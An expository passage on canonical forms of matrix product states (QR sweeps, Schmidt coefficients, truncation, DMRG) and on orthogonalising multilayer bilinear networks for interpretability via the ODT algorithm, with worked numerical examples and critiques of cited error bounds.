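3. *Keep Q.* Cut Q back into n blocks of χ rows each. These blocks are the new matrices of site k.
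4. *Pass R on.* Replace each matrix T_{k+1}(j) of the next site with RT_{k+1}(j), and go to site k + 1.

The array stays the same, because Q times R equals the old stack. When R is invertible, the four steps amount to a gauge transformation with X = R⁻¹. When the stack has fewer rows than columns, Q is square and the bond shrinks to the number of rows. For instance, the first bond never needs a dimension above n.

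The new matrices of site k satisfy

Σᵢ Q(i)ᵀQ(i) = I,

which is the isometry condition QᵀQ = I written in blocks. A site with this property is *left-normalised*.

For the chain AB, stacking the two rows of the first site gives A itself. Its QR decomposition has a Q with columns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and a remainder with rows (5, 0.4) and (0, 0.3). Multiplying the remainder into B gives the matrix with rows

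(5, 4) and (0, 3).

The factor of 10 from B is now in the same matrix as the small numbers it multiplies, so the second hidden direction no longer looks negligible. Applying QR directly to M gives the same Q and the same remainder.

At the last site, the matrices are the columns (5, 0) and (4, 3). Stacked, they form the column (5, 0, 4, 3), whose length is √50 ≈ 7.07. Q is that column divided by its length, and R is the length, which equals the norm of M.

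### Left, right and mixed canonical forms

Once the sweep reaches the right end, every site is left-normalised and the chain is in *left-canonical form*. The leftover number is the norm of ψ, which one can store separately or set to 1.

The *right-canonical form* is the mirror image of the left-canonical form. The sweep starts at the right end and places each site's matrices side by side instead of stacking them. It then factors the result into a remainder times a matrix with orthonormal rows, and passes the remainder to the next site on the left. Each finished site is *right-normalised*, meaning its matrices satisfy Σᵢ T(i)T(i)ᵀ = I.

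To reach the *mixed canonical form*, one sweeps inwards from both ends and stops at a chosen site k. All sites to the left of k are then left-normalised and all sites to the right are right-normalised. The tensor C at site k, called the *orthogonality centre*, has absorbed the remainders from both sides and need not satisfy either normalisation condition. Moving the centre to a neighbouring site then takes only one more QR decomposition.

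After one QR step, the chain for M has the isometry Q at the first site and its centre, the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (0, 3), at the second. Starting from the right instead puts the centre at the first site. B is diag(1, 10) times the identity, which has orthonormal rows, and passing diag(1, 10) left into A gives M, which is now the centre.

### Why the centre is enough

If every tensor except the centre C is held fixed, each entry of ψ is a linear function of the entries of C. So ψ = JC, where C is written as a vector of nχ² numbers and J is a matrix with one row for each entry of ψ. For 30 two-level particles and bonds of dimension 100, J has about a billion rows and 20,000 columns. In practice J is never written out, but the canonical form guarantees that its columns are orthonormal.

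This follows from computing JᵀJ, which joins each fixed tensor to a copy of itself. At the left end, the sum over i₁ of T₁(i₁)ᵀT₁(i₁) is the identity, so the first site drops out. The sum at the second site then also gives the identity, and so on up to site k − 1. The same happens from the right down to site k + 1, which leaves JᵀJ = I. *Structure-preserving compression of Matrix Product States* (2026) uses this to replace inner products of whole states with inner products of their centre tensors, provided that the other tensors are the same in both states.

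The norm of ψ is therefore the norm of C. For M, the squared norm is 25 + 16 + 9 = 50 with the centre at the second site and 9 + 16 + 25 = 50 with the centre at the first. In the original description, A has squared norm 25.25 and B has squared norm 101, and neither these numbers nor their product equals the squared norm of M.

The centre also determines every quantity that involves only its own site. With the centre at the second site, the column for a second index of 2 is (4, 3). Its squared length is 25 out of a total of 50, so the probability that the second index equals 2 is one half. The second column of M also has squared length 25, which confirms the result. The same calculation on B, whose columns have squared lengths 1 and 100, incorrectly gives 99 percent. *Introduction to matrix-product states and tensor networks* (2026) includes a short program that demonstrates this mistake.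 It computes the average of one spin from its tensor before and after moving the centre there, and only the result after the move is correct.

For the first index, the centre has to be at the first site. The rows of M then give probabilities of 9/50 and 41/50.

Computing a local average from the centre saves many operations when the chain is long. Ulrich Schollwöck, in *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states*, estimates that this takes about n²χ² operations, while contracting the whole chain with its copy takes about Lnχ³. For 100 two-level particles and bonds of dimension 100, the local average takes 40,000 operations and the full contraction takes 200 million. A correlation between two distant sites still requires the tensors between them.

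### Schmidt coefficients

Cutting the chain at one bond lets us write ψ as a matrix Ψ, with the indices left of the cut grouped into rows and those right of it into columns. Physicists call the nonzero singular values of Ψ the *Schmidt coefficients* of the cut. For a cut through the middle of 30 two-valued indices, Ψ has 32,768 rows and as many columns, but the canonical form lets us compute the Schmidt coefficients from a much smaller matrix.

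Put the centre next to the cut, factor it once more, and leave the remainder R on the bond instead of multiplying it into the next site. Then

Ψ = E R Fᵀ,

where the tensors to the left of the cut make up E and those to the right make up F. Both are isometries. If the SVD of R is USVᵀ, then Ψ = (EU)S(FV)ᵀ. EU and FV are isometries too, so this is an SVD of Ψ. The singular values of the small matrix R are therefore those of the huge matrix Ψ, apart from zeros.

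For M, R has rows (5, 4) and (0, 3), and F is the identity. The product RᵀR has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), with eigenvalues 45 and 5. The Schmidt coefficients are √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24, and the decomposition is

M = √45 · l₁r₁ᵀ + √5 · l₂r₂ᵀ,

with l₁ = (1, 3)/√10, r₁ = (1, 1)/√2, l₂ = (3, −1)/√10 and r₂ = (1, −1)/√2.

The coefficients are gauge-invariant because they are singular values of Ψ, which is defined without reference to the tensors. They do depend on the order of the sites and the position of the cut.

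In quantum mechanics the Schmidt coefficients measure entanglement. If only one is nonzero, ψ is a product of one state for the left part and one for the right, so the two parts are independent. Otherwise the two parts are entangled. Dividing each squared coefficient by the sum of the squares gives weights p₁, p₂, and so on, and the entanglement entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. For M the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with a maximum of 1 bit for a bond of dimension 2.

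### The best cut at one bond

Dropping the smallest singular values of a matrix gives a squared error equal to the sum of their squares, which is the smallest error possible for a matrix of the reduced rank. Truncating Ψ this way also gives the best approximation of the array ψ with a narrower bond at the cut, because Ψ and ψ contain the same numbers.

Keeping only the singular value √45 replaces M with the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). This loses 5 of the 50 units of squared norm, or 10 percent, and no rank-one matrix is closer to M. The table compares this truncation with other ways to reduce the same bond to dimension 1. The middle column gives the dropped part's share of the squared norm of the matrix used to choose what to drop.

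| What one drops | Apparent loss | Actual loss in M |
|---|---|---|
| Second column of A | 1% | 50% |
| Smaller singular value of A | 0.4% | 17.8% |
| Second row of the centre, after QR only | 18% | 18% |
| Smaller Schmidt coefficient | 10% | 10% |

The second row of the table shows that an SVD alone is not enough. It finds the best approximation of A, but B then stretches the error. After the QR step, the apparent and actual losses agree because the rest of the chain is an isometry, which preserves lengths. The QR axes are still not the best ones to truncate along, so the SVD has to act on the centre after the sweep.

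How much one can truncate depends on how quickly the Schmidt coefficients decay, and the algebra does not guarantee that they decay at all. In a one-dimensional system with short-range interactions and an energy gap above the ground state, the ground state's entanglement entropy across a cut stays bounded as the chain grows, and Schollwöck reports that the coefficients usually decay exponentially. In two dimensions, the entropy grows with the length of the boundary, so the bond dimension has to grow exponentially with the width of the system.

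### Cutting several bonds

To shrink every bond, one starts from a left-canonical chain and sweeps from right to left. At each bond one computes the SVD, drops the smallest singular values and multiplies what remains of US into the site on the left. For a normalised state, Schollwöck gives the bound

squared error ≤ 2 Σₖ εₖ,

where εₖ is the sum of the squared singular values dropped at bond k. If each of 29 bonds loses 10⁻¹⁰, the total squared error is at most 5.8 × 10⁻⁹.

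The result is not the best possible chain with those bond dimensions, because each truncation acts on tensors already changed by earlier ones and is made without regard to later ones. *Post-Matrix Product State Methods* (2013) treats discarding small Schmidt coefficients as optimal for one bond and as a good first guess for several.

To improve on this guess, one can hold all but one tensor of the smaller chain fixed, choose that tensor to minimise the distance to the original, and repeat along the chain. In general, each choice requires solving a linear system Pv = b, where v contains the unknown entries and P is the Gram matrix of the fixed tensors. In mixed canonical form P is the identity, so v = b. Schollwöck recommends starting from the SVD result because a random start needs many extra sweeps. The procedure can still stop at a suboptimal solution.

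### Vidal's form

A mixed canonical form displays the Schmidt coefficients of one cut at a time. Vidal, in *Efficient classical simulation of slightly entangled quantum computations*, introduced a form that displays them all:

ψ(i₁, …, i_L) = Γ₁(i₁) λ₁ Γ₂(i₂) λ₂ ⋯ λ_{L−1} Γ_L(i_L).

Each λₖ is a diagonal matrix of the Schmidt coefficients of the cut at bond k, and the matrices Γₖ(i) belong to the sites. For M, the rows of Γ₁ are the rows of the matrix with columns l₁ and l₂, the diagonal of λ₁ is (√45, √5), and Γ₂ comes from r₁ and r₂.

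Regrouping the Γ and λ factors then gives any canonical form. For a normalised state, the products λₖ₋₁Γₖ are left-normalised and the products Γₖλₖ are right-normalised, so one can put the centre anywhere without another factorization.

Vidal wanted to simulate quantum computers on classical ones. In this form, an operation on one qubit changes only that qubit's Γ. An operation on two neighbouring qubits changes only their two Γs and the λ between them, and computing the update takes about χ³ steps regardless of the chain's length. Vidal concluded that a quantum computation on pure states can be exponentially faster than a classical one only if its entanglement grows with the size of the problem.

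The form has a numerical weakness. A sweep produces the left-normalised product λₖ₋₁Γₖ, so recovering Γₖ means dividing by the Schmidt coefficients, many of which are tiny in an accurate calculation. If one of them is 10⁻⁸, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the corresponding row becomes an error of 10⁻⁸ in Γₖ. A direction with such a small coefficient hardly affects the state, but the enlarged error can spoil the orthonormality that later steps rely on. Schollwöck advises treating coefficients below about 10⁻⁸ as zero and removing their directions from the bond.

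Hastings (2009), in *Light Cone Matrix Product*, ran into the problem with bond dimensions above 1,000. The algorithm used there multiplied by λ, computed an SVD and then multiplied by λ⁻¹, which magnified any error in the SVD. To avoid the division, Hastings stored the products Γλ instead of Γ. In a two-site update, let K be the matrix that combines the two sites before multiplication by the λ on their left. The SVD of λK is Xλ̃Y, where Y has orthonormal rows. The new right-hand tensor is Y. The new left-hand tensor should be λ⁻¹Xλ̃, and since Xλ̃ = λKYᵀ, this equals KYᵀ, which takes one extra matrix multiplication and no division.

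*Connecting Entanglement in Time and Space* (2014) reports instability from small singular values in one system even at very modest bond dimensions, but offers no explanation.

### What each step leaves free

After a QR sweep, every bond still has a gauge freedom of rotations and reflections. If Q is an isometry and O is an orthogonal matrix, QO is also an isometry, and the next site can absorb Oᵀ. The *Les Houches Lecture Notes on Tensor Networks* (2025) state the same result for the complex case, where the remaining gauge matrices are unitary.

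A QR routine with a fixed sign convention returns a definite answer, but the answer depends on the particular A and B from which the sweep starts. For example, swapping the two columns of A and the two rows of B is a gauge transformation. After the swap, the sweep begins with the column (0, 0.5), so Q has columns (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the centre has rows (4, 5) and (3, 0) instead of (5, 4) and (0, 3). Both chains represent M and are canonical with the centre at the second site, and their centres have the same singular values. Yet anyone who interpreted the individual hidden axes would describe the two chains differently.

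*Out of equilibrium dynamics with Matrix Product States* (2012) describes choosing a centre as fixing the chain uniquely, up to degeneracies in the Schmidt decomposition. The two chains for M both satisfy the normalisation conditions even though M's Schmidt coefficients are distinct, so those conditions alone do not make the chain unique. Uniqueness also requires the SVD, with the singular vectors as the axes of the bond.

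Perez-Garcia and colleagues show how to satisfy both requirements along the whole chain. They first sweep from the right to make every site right-normalised. Then they sweep from the left. At each bond they diagonalise the Gram matrix of everything to its left, rotate the bond to the eigenvectors, and remove directions whose eigenvalue is zero. The finished tensors of a normalised state satisfy

Σᵢ T_k(i)T_k(i)ᵀ = I and Σᵢ T_k(i)ᵀ Λ_{k−1} T_k(i) = Λ_k,

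where Λ_k is the diagonal matrix of squared Schmidt coefficients at bond k. This form is unique up to the order of the axes and the freedom within the Schmidt decomposition itself. Listing the coefficients in descending order settles the order of the axes when no two are equal.

The Schmidt decomposition is an SVD, so it leaves the signs free (phases, for complex arrays), as well as rotations among directions with equal coefficients. If M were 5 times the identity, both coefficients would be 5, and any two perpendicular directions would serve as l₁ and l₂. When coefficients are nearly equal, noise in the tensors can change the directions substantially.

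| Conditions on a bond of dimension χ | Remaining changes of basis | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | χ² |
| Isometries from a QR sweep | Rotations and reflections | χ(χ − 1)/2 |
| Schmidt axes in descending order, all coefficients different | Sign flips | 0 |
| Schmidt axes in descending order, m coefficients equal | Sign flips, rotations among the m directions | m(m − 1)/2 |

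On a bond of dimension 100, the QR sweep reduces 10,000 free dimensions to 4,950, and the SVD removes the rest if the coefficients differ. In *The minimal canonical form of a tensor network*, Acuaviva, Makam and colleagues (2022) instead choose the tensors with the smallest norm. This rule leaves unitary freedom, and the resulting form differs from the usual ones even for a chain.

### The density matrix renormalisation group

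The density matrix renormalisation group (DMRG), which Steve White invented in 1992, finds the lowest-energy state of a chain of quantum particles. A large symmetric matrix H, the Hamiltonian, gives the energy of a state ψ as

E = ψᵀHψ / ψᵀψ.

If ψ is a matrix product state, each of its entries is a product of L unknown matrices, so minimising E over all of them at once is a badly nonlinear problem. DMRG changes one tensor at a time. Let v be the list of its entries, so that ψ = Jv with the other tensors held fixed. The energy becomes

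E = vᵀ(JᵀHJ)v / vᵀ(JᵀJ)v,

and at its minimum v satisfies

(JᵀHJ)v = E(JᵀJ)v.

This is a *generalised eigenvalue problem*, because the Gram matrix N = JᵀJ appears on the right-hand side. It becomes numerically difficult when N is badly conditioned, that is, when some changes to v hardly affect ψ while others of the same size affect it strongly.

The chain AB already has this defect. If A is fixed and B varies, N acts on each column of B as AᵀA, which has rows (25, 2) and (2, 0.25). Its eigenvalues are about 25.16 and 0.089, a ratio of 281. One QR step replaces A with Q, and QᵀQ is the identity.

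In mixed canonical form with v at the centre, N is the identity for any chain with open ends, so the problem becomes the ordinary eigenvalue problem (JᵀHJ)v = Ev. An invertible change of basis on the neighbouring bonds doesn't alter which states ψ the varying tensor can produce. The lowest energy at this step is therefore the same in every gauge, but the canonical form makes it easier to compute accurately.

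The algorithm begins with a right-canonical chain and its centre at the first site. At each site it does the following:

1. It solves the eigenvalue problem for the centre, with the current tensor as the starting guess.
2. It factors the solution by QR or SVD and keeps the isometry.
3. It multiplies the remainder into the next site, which becomes the new centre and supplies the next starting guess.

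The sweep reverses at the right end, and sweeping continues until the energy stops falling. One factorization per step is enough to keep N equal to the identity. For two-level particles and bonds of dimension 1,000, v has two million entries, too many for a full diagonalization, so programs use iterative methods that find only the lowest eigenvector.

The energy can never rise in this process, but it can settle in a local minimum. Schollwöck suggests checking the variance ψᵀH²ψ − (ψᵀHψ)² of the normalised state ψ. The variance is zero for an exact eigenstate, but a small variance doesn't prove that the state is the lowest eigenstate, so practitioners also repeat the calculation with wider bonds until the results converge.

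The simplification depends on the chain having ends. A ring has no boundary from which a sweep could start and turn all the other tensors into an isometric environment for the centre, so *Stiffness in 1D Matrix Product States with periodic boundary conditions* (2011) keeps the generalised problem. It inserts matrices X and Y on the two bonds around the varying tensor, choosing them so that the leading part of N becomes the identity and the rest is a correction. Networks that branch without loops don't have this difficulty, and *Orthogonalisation* applies the same sweep to stacks of bilinear layers.

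## Orthogonalising a multilayer bilinear network

When one bilinear layer feeds directly into another, the connection between them has the same gauge freedom as a bond in a matrix product state. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to put a trained network into canonical form. It writes the network as a tree of tensors and sweeps through it with matrix factorizations to obtain hidden axes ordered by their contribution to the norm of the whole network. In an image classifier with three layers of width 256, deleting about 70 percent of these axes did not reduce accuracy.

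### A bilinear layer as a tensor

Hidden unit h of a bilinear layer computes (uₕ·x)(vₕ·x), and the layer's kth output adds up the units with weights Pₖₕ. Multiplying out the products gives

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Bₖᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, with Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ Pₖₕ uₕᵢ vₕⱼ.

The third-order tensor B describes the layer completely. Each output k has an *interaction matrix*, whose (i, j) entry Bₖᵢⱼ is the weight on the product of inputs i and j. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the sum of Bₖᵢⱼ and Bₖⱼᵢ affects the output. Replacing both entries with their average makes the interaction matrix symmetric and leaves the function unchanged.

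Such a layer can only produce products of two inputs. Appending a constant 1 to the input adds linear terms (1·xᵢ) and a constant term (1·1). Biases enter the tensor in the same way.

A small example will serve for the rest of the method. Let a layer with two inputs compute y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = 40x₁x₂, and let the readout be 3y₁ + 0.1y₂. The output is

z = 3x₁² + 4x₁x₂,

and its symmetric interaction matrix has rows (3, 2) and (2, 0).

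### Eigenvectors of a single layer

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and orthonormal eigenvectors wᵢ, so any output of a bilinear layer, or any weighted combination of outputs, equals

Σᵢ λᵢ (wᵢ·x)².

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) uses this to interpret a layer from its weights alone. In the example, the eigenvalues are 4 and −1 and the eigenvectors are (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5, so z = 4(2x₁ + x₂)²/5 − (x₁ − 2x₂)²/5. There is no longer a cross term, so each direction raises or lowers the output on its own. It does so equally for x and −x because the projection onto each direction is squared.

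Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits and computed the eigenvectors for each digit's output. In one model, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large. The top positive eigenvector for a digit looked like the whole digit or one of its characteristic strokes, while the negative ones mostly matched strokes that the digit lacks. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percent. Across five training runs, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on model size. However, the eigenvectors looked clean only when the training images had added noise. Without it, they concentrated on a few outlying pixels, a sign of overfitting.

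One experiment used a task with a known solution, taken from a public interpretability challenge. An image is labelled "true" if it resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. A bilinear model trained on this task had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed exactly this similarity. Because the model squares the image's projection onto the eigenvector, a single direction detects both the picture and its negative.

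A language model has no short list of outputs to analyse, so Pearce and colleagues took output directions from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to represent activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a six-layer transformer trained on children's stories, one direction became active after words such as "not" and raised the probability of positive words. Two eigenvectors reproduced its activation with a correlation of 0.66. They say they cherry-picked this case, but across three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors reproduced the activations of most directions with a correlation above 0.75 when the direction was active.

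The result is sensitive to the dictionary. Training an autoencoder 16 times as long raised the mean correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, but reduced the reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15.

The eigenvectors also depend on the coordinates of the layer's input. If the example's second input is stored as 2x₂ and the weights are adjusted to keep the function the same, the interaction matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are about 3.30 and −0.30 instead of 4 and −1. An arbitrary change of basis preserves only the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues.

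When a layer reads pixels directly, its input coordinates come from the data. But Pearce and colleagues' digit classifiers have a linear embedding before the bilinear layer, so the eigenvectors lie in the embedding's output space, and inserting an invertible matrix there would change them. A network with several layers has this problem at every bond. Orthogonalising the network solves it by fixing an inner product on each bond.

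### From a stack of layers to a tree

Dooms and colleagues call their architecture a χ-net, short for "Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network". It consists of a linear embedding E, L bilinear layers with tensors F₁ to F_L, called *cores*, and a linear unembedding W that produces the class scores. Each output of a core is a product of two linear functions of its input. There is no separate output matrix P, because the next core can absorb it.

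A core is linear in each of its two inputs, but both inputs are the same vector, so the layer is quadratic. Drawing the two copies as separate branches unfolds the network. Each branch is the output of the layer below, which has two branches of its own, and so on down to the embedding. Three layers give a balanced binary tree with eight copies of the input at its leaves. All cores at the same level are identical.

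For greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels with a constant appended, eight input indices and ten classes, the tree represents a tensor with about 10²⁵ entries, although the network that generates them has fewer than a million weights. A network with L layers computes polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ, or 8 for three layers. Without the constant, every term in the three-layer case would have degree exactly 8, which would poorly fit problems that depend mainly on low-degree terms.

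Mathematicians used trees of this kind before anyone applied them to trained classifiers. *Learning with tree-based tensor formats* (Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil, 2018) treats them as sparse deep networks, in which a balanced tree resembles a convolutional network and a chain resembles a recurrent one. Each leaf in these models receives a different variable and each node has its own weights, whereas all the leaves of a χ-net receive the same input and each level shares one set of weights. Neither kind of tree has loops, which matters for the canonical form because cutting any bond then splits the network into two parts.

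Dividing each input by its own length is not a polynomial operation, so normalising this way would have prevented the network from being a tensor network. Dooms and colleagues instead divided by an average norm during training. After training, this average is a fixed number that can be absorbed into the neighbouring matrix, so the network is exactly a tensor network up to the final softmax.

### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

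The algorithm, ODT for short, has one pass from input to output, one pass back, and a final step that removes dimensions.

#### Orthogonalisation

This pass starts from the trained matrices and returns an equivalent network in which the embedding and all the cores are isometries. It uses the *RQ decomposition*, which factors a wide matrix into a small triangular matrix R times a matrix Q with orthonormal rows. The embedding is already a matrix. A core of width h becomes one with h rows, one for each output, and h² columns, one for each pair of inputs. At each layer the algorithm

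1. factors the matrix into RQ,
2. keeps Q as the new layer, and
3. multiplies R into *both* inputs of the next core, replacing Fᵢ₊₁ with Fᵢ₊₁(R ⊗ R).

Here R ⊗ R applies R to each of the two inputs. Each step works as it does along a chain, except that the next tensor absorbs R twice. The last remainder goes into the unembedding, which has only one input.

In the example, the embedding is the identity and needs no change. The core has rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 20, 20, 0), with columns for the pairs 11, 12, 21 and 22. The rows have lengths 1 and 28.3, so R is diagonal with these entries, and the readout changes from (3, 0.1) to (3, 2.83). An SVD of the original core would have given y₂ a singular value about 28 times that of y₁. But after the readout absorbs the row lengths, y₂ contributes 8 to the squared norm and y₁ contributes 9.

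#### Why the isometries cancel

Let Sᵢ be the part of the tree below one copy of the ith core's output, including the core itself, written as a matrix from all the input copies below it to that output. Then S₀ = E and Sᵢ = Fᵢ(Sᵢ₋₁ ⊗ Sᵢ₋₁). After the sweep, EEᵀ = I and FᵢFᵢᵀ = I. If Sᵢ₋₁Sᵢ₋₁ᵀ is also the identity, then

SᵢSᵢᵀ = Fᵢ(Sᵢ₋₁Sᵢ₋₁ᵀ ⊗ Sᵢ₋₁Sᵢ₋₁ᵀ)Fᵢᵀ = FᵢFᵢᵀ = I.

Multiplying the network by its own transpose therefore cancels everything below a bond. The unembedding is the orthogonality centre, so its norm equals that of the whole 10²⁵-entry tensor.

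#### Diagonalisation

The return pass takes the orthogonalised network and computes a Gram matrix for each bond, beginning with G_{L+1} = WᵀW just below the unembedding. The Gram matrix for the bond that enters core Fᵢ is

Gᵢ(a, b) = Σ Fᵢ(l; a, c) Gᵢ₊₁(l, m) Fᵢ(m; b, c),

where the sum runs over l, m and c. The index c belongs to the core's other input. The formula can simply set c equal in the two copies of the core because the branch below that input has cancelled to the identity. The same happens at every fork between the bond and the output, so only the path to the output is left to compute.

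The eigendecomposition Gᵢ = VᵢΛᵢVᵢᵀ gives the new axes as the columns of Vᵢ, in order of importance. The eigenvalues in Λᵢ are the squared singular values of the entire network cut at that bond, so they correspond to squared Schmidt coefficients. At every bond, they add up to the squared norm of the network. A layer's bond appears many times in the tree, but symmetrised cores make all the copies equivalent, so one Gram matrix per layer is enough.

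In the example, the bond above the core carries two numbers, y₁ and y₂, but the readout uses only one combination of them, so the bond's eigenvalues are 17 and 0. The bond below the core has a Gram matrix with rows (13, 6) and (6, 4), whose eigenvalues are 16 and 1. These are the squares of the interaction matrix's eigenvalues, 4 and −1, and the two matrices have the same eigenvectors. For one layer with a single output and an orthonormal embedding, ODT therefore finds the same axes as Pearce and colleagues' method.

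#### Truncation

The last step rotates every bond to its new axes and keeps the first rᵢ of them. With Vᵢ cut down to rᵢ columns, the core becomes

Vᵢ₊₁ᵀ Fᵢ (Vᵢ ⊗ Vᵢ).

Keeping every column makes this a gauge transformation, while dropping some produces a smaller network that computes an approximation.

The truncated cores are only approximately isometries, although Dooms and colleagues write that they still are isometries. Reducing both bonds of the example to one dimension leaves a core with the single entry 4/√17 ≈ 0.97, whereas an isometry would have 1. Another orthogonalising sweep would restore the isometry.

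#### Cost

Factoring an h by h² matrix, multiplying R into the next core and computing a Gram matrix each take on the order of h⁴ operations, while the eigendecomposition of an h by h matrix takes only on the order of h³. Because the nodes at each level of the tree share their weights, the total over L layers is O(Lh⁴), which is linear in depth even though the number of nodes doubles with each layer.

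At width 256, h⁴ is about 4 billion, so the computation is small. Dooms and colleagues expect memory to run out first, because each core must be stored as h³ numbers. That is 17 million numbers at width 256 and 69 billion at width 4,096.

### The error bound

Hierarchical SVD is the standard truncation method for tree tensor networks. Its squared error is at most the sum of the squared singular values discarded at all the bonds. A χ-net with L layers has 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 bonds when unfolded, or 15 for three layers. If each bond loses at most a fraction ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) of the squared norm, the relative error of the whole tensor is at most ε. To keep the error within 10 percent in a three-layer network, each bond can lose up to 0.067 percent of the squared norm. A direction discarded at the embedding adds to the bound eight times, once for each copy, compared with once for a direction discarded just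 below the unembedding.

Dooms and colleagues follow the proof for hierarchical SVD but state the condition as

‖Gᵢ‖² − ‖Gᵢ′‖² ≤ ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) · ‖Gᵢ‖²,

where Gᵢ′ is the truncated Gram matrix and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. They conclude that ‖χ − χ′‖ ≤ ε‖χ‖. But the singular values are the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues, as *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format* (2017) spells out for the standard method. ‖Gᵢ‖² is therefore a sum of fourth powers of singular values, which makes small ones look much less important than they are.

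As written, the condition fails in the two-input example. Dropping the smaller direction below the core removes 1 from ‖G₁‖² = 16² + 1² = 257. With L = 1 there are three bonds, so the relative error should be at most √(3/257) ≈ 0.11, but it is 1/√17 ≈ 0.24. Replacing ‖Gᵢ‖² with the trace of Gᵢ, the sum of its eigenvalues, restores the standard bound, which here is √(3/17) ≈ 0.42. The mistake is probably notational, since Dooms and colleagues call the entries of Λᵢ singular values. It doesn't affect their accuracy results, which they measured directly.

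For a balanced tree with d indices, the error of hierarchical SVD is at most √(2d − 3) times the smallest error achievable with the same bond dimensions, according to *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014). For a chain, the factor is √(d − 1). *An Efficient Randomized Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2026) restates the tree bound and proves a bound at most √d times larger for a method that works through the tree in the opposite direction. The same reasoning gives a three-layer χ-net a factor of √15 ≈ 3.9, slightly more than the √13 ≈ 3.6 for an ordinary tree with eight indices, because the χ-net also has an output index.

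### The house-number experiment

Dooms and colleagues tested the method on SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from street-view photographs of house numbers. These are much harder to classify than the usual handwritten digits, and a linear model reaches only 23 percent accuracy. They converted the images to greyscale, added noise to them during training, and compared χ-nets of width 256 with ReLU networks.

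| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The χ-nets trail the ReLU networks by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points at every depth, although the paper's abstract describes the accuracies as equal. Longer training also helped the ReLU networks more reliably.

They applied ODT to the three-layer model. Removing about 70 percent of the bond dimensions left its accuracy unchanged, and removing about 90 percent lowered it slightly. For comparison, they ran an SVD on each layer separately and measured the effective dimension of each bond, a smooth count of the dimensions that carry appreciable weight.

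| Bond | Layer-by-layer SVD | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to first core | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| First to second core | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Second to third core | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Third core to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

No layer has low rank by itself. The low-rank structure appears only when the calculation includes the rest of the network, as with the tensors of a chain.

After diagonalisation, each row of the embedding is a pattern of pixels, which Dooms and colleagues call an *atom*. Some atoms look like rough digits and others are localised edge detectors. One responds only to the constant input, although no step in the algorithm explicitly separates the constant. In the first two cores, the interaction matrices are sparse, and interactions with the constant make up about 90 percent of their norm. Multiplying by a constant is a linear operation, so these two layers mostly add atoms together.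 The third core multiplies many features together.

To find the features the network uses to recognise each digit, the paper combines the third core with the unembedding, computes eigenvectors for each class, and traces them back to the pixels through the nearly linear early layers. The top eigenvector for each class looks like a typical example of that digit. The second tends to show its most prominent stroke. Negative eigenvectors usually show a stroke that would turn the digit into another one, such as a line closing the top of a 5.

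A few eigenvectors don't always explain a prediction, though. For one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect belonged to the digit 9. The network still classified the image as a 3 because many features with small negative effects together lowered the score for 9.

### What the low dimensions depend on

The constant input accounts for much of the difference between the two columns of effective dimensions, because a smooth count falls sharply when one direction dominates. For instance, Pearce and colleagues measure effective rank as (Σ|λ|)²/Σλ², which gives 14 for fourteen equal values of 1. Adding a single value of 30 reduces it to 2.1. When Dooms and colleagues left out the constant, the effective dimension was about 14 in every layer, well below the 83 to 229 from layer-by-layer SVD but well above the two or three found with the constant included. They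 suggest that 14 reflects the intrinsic dimension of the dataset, which a comparison across datasets could test.

Some of the compression is also due to the small number of outputs. With ten classes, the unembedding has rank at most 10, so at least 246 of the 256 dimensions below it have no effect on the output. For this reason alone, about a quarter of the dimensions across the four bonds can be removed, whatever the network has learned.

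The model is also small and an easy case to interpret. Its first two cores are mostly linear, so it behaves much like a single quadratic layer on top of a linear map, which makes the eigenvectors simple to trace back to the pixels. The one-layer χ-net is only 1.6 points less accurate. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that deeper models may contain interactions across several layers that are harder to interpret.

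ODT ranks directions by their share of the tensor's norm, not by their effect on the loss. In Grelier and colleagues' models, the norm of the tensor equals the root-mean-square value of the function, because the variables at the leaves are independent and the basis functions are orthonormal. The leaves of a χ-net all receive the same image, but the norm of its tensor measures the average response to eight unrelated inputs.

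A small error in the norm only loosely limits the error in the class scores. For an input of length |x|, including the constant component, the scores of a three-layer network can change by up to ε‖χ‖·|x|⁸, which is 256ε‖χ‖ for an input of length 2. In the experiment, the loss dipped after about 90 percent of the dimensions had been removed, instead of rising steadily. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the discarded directions held spurious correlations that do more harm when only some of them are removed. They leave a bound on the loss to future work. Weighting the directions by data means choosing a different inner product.

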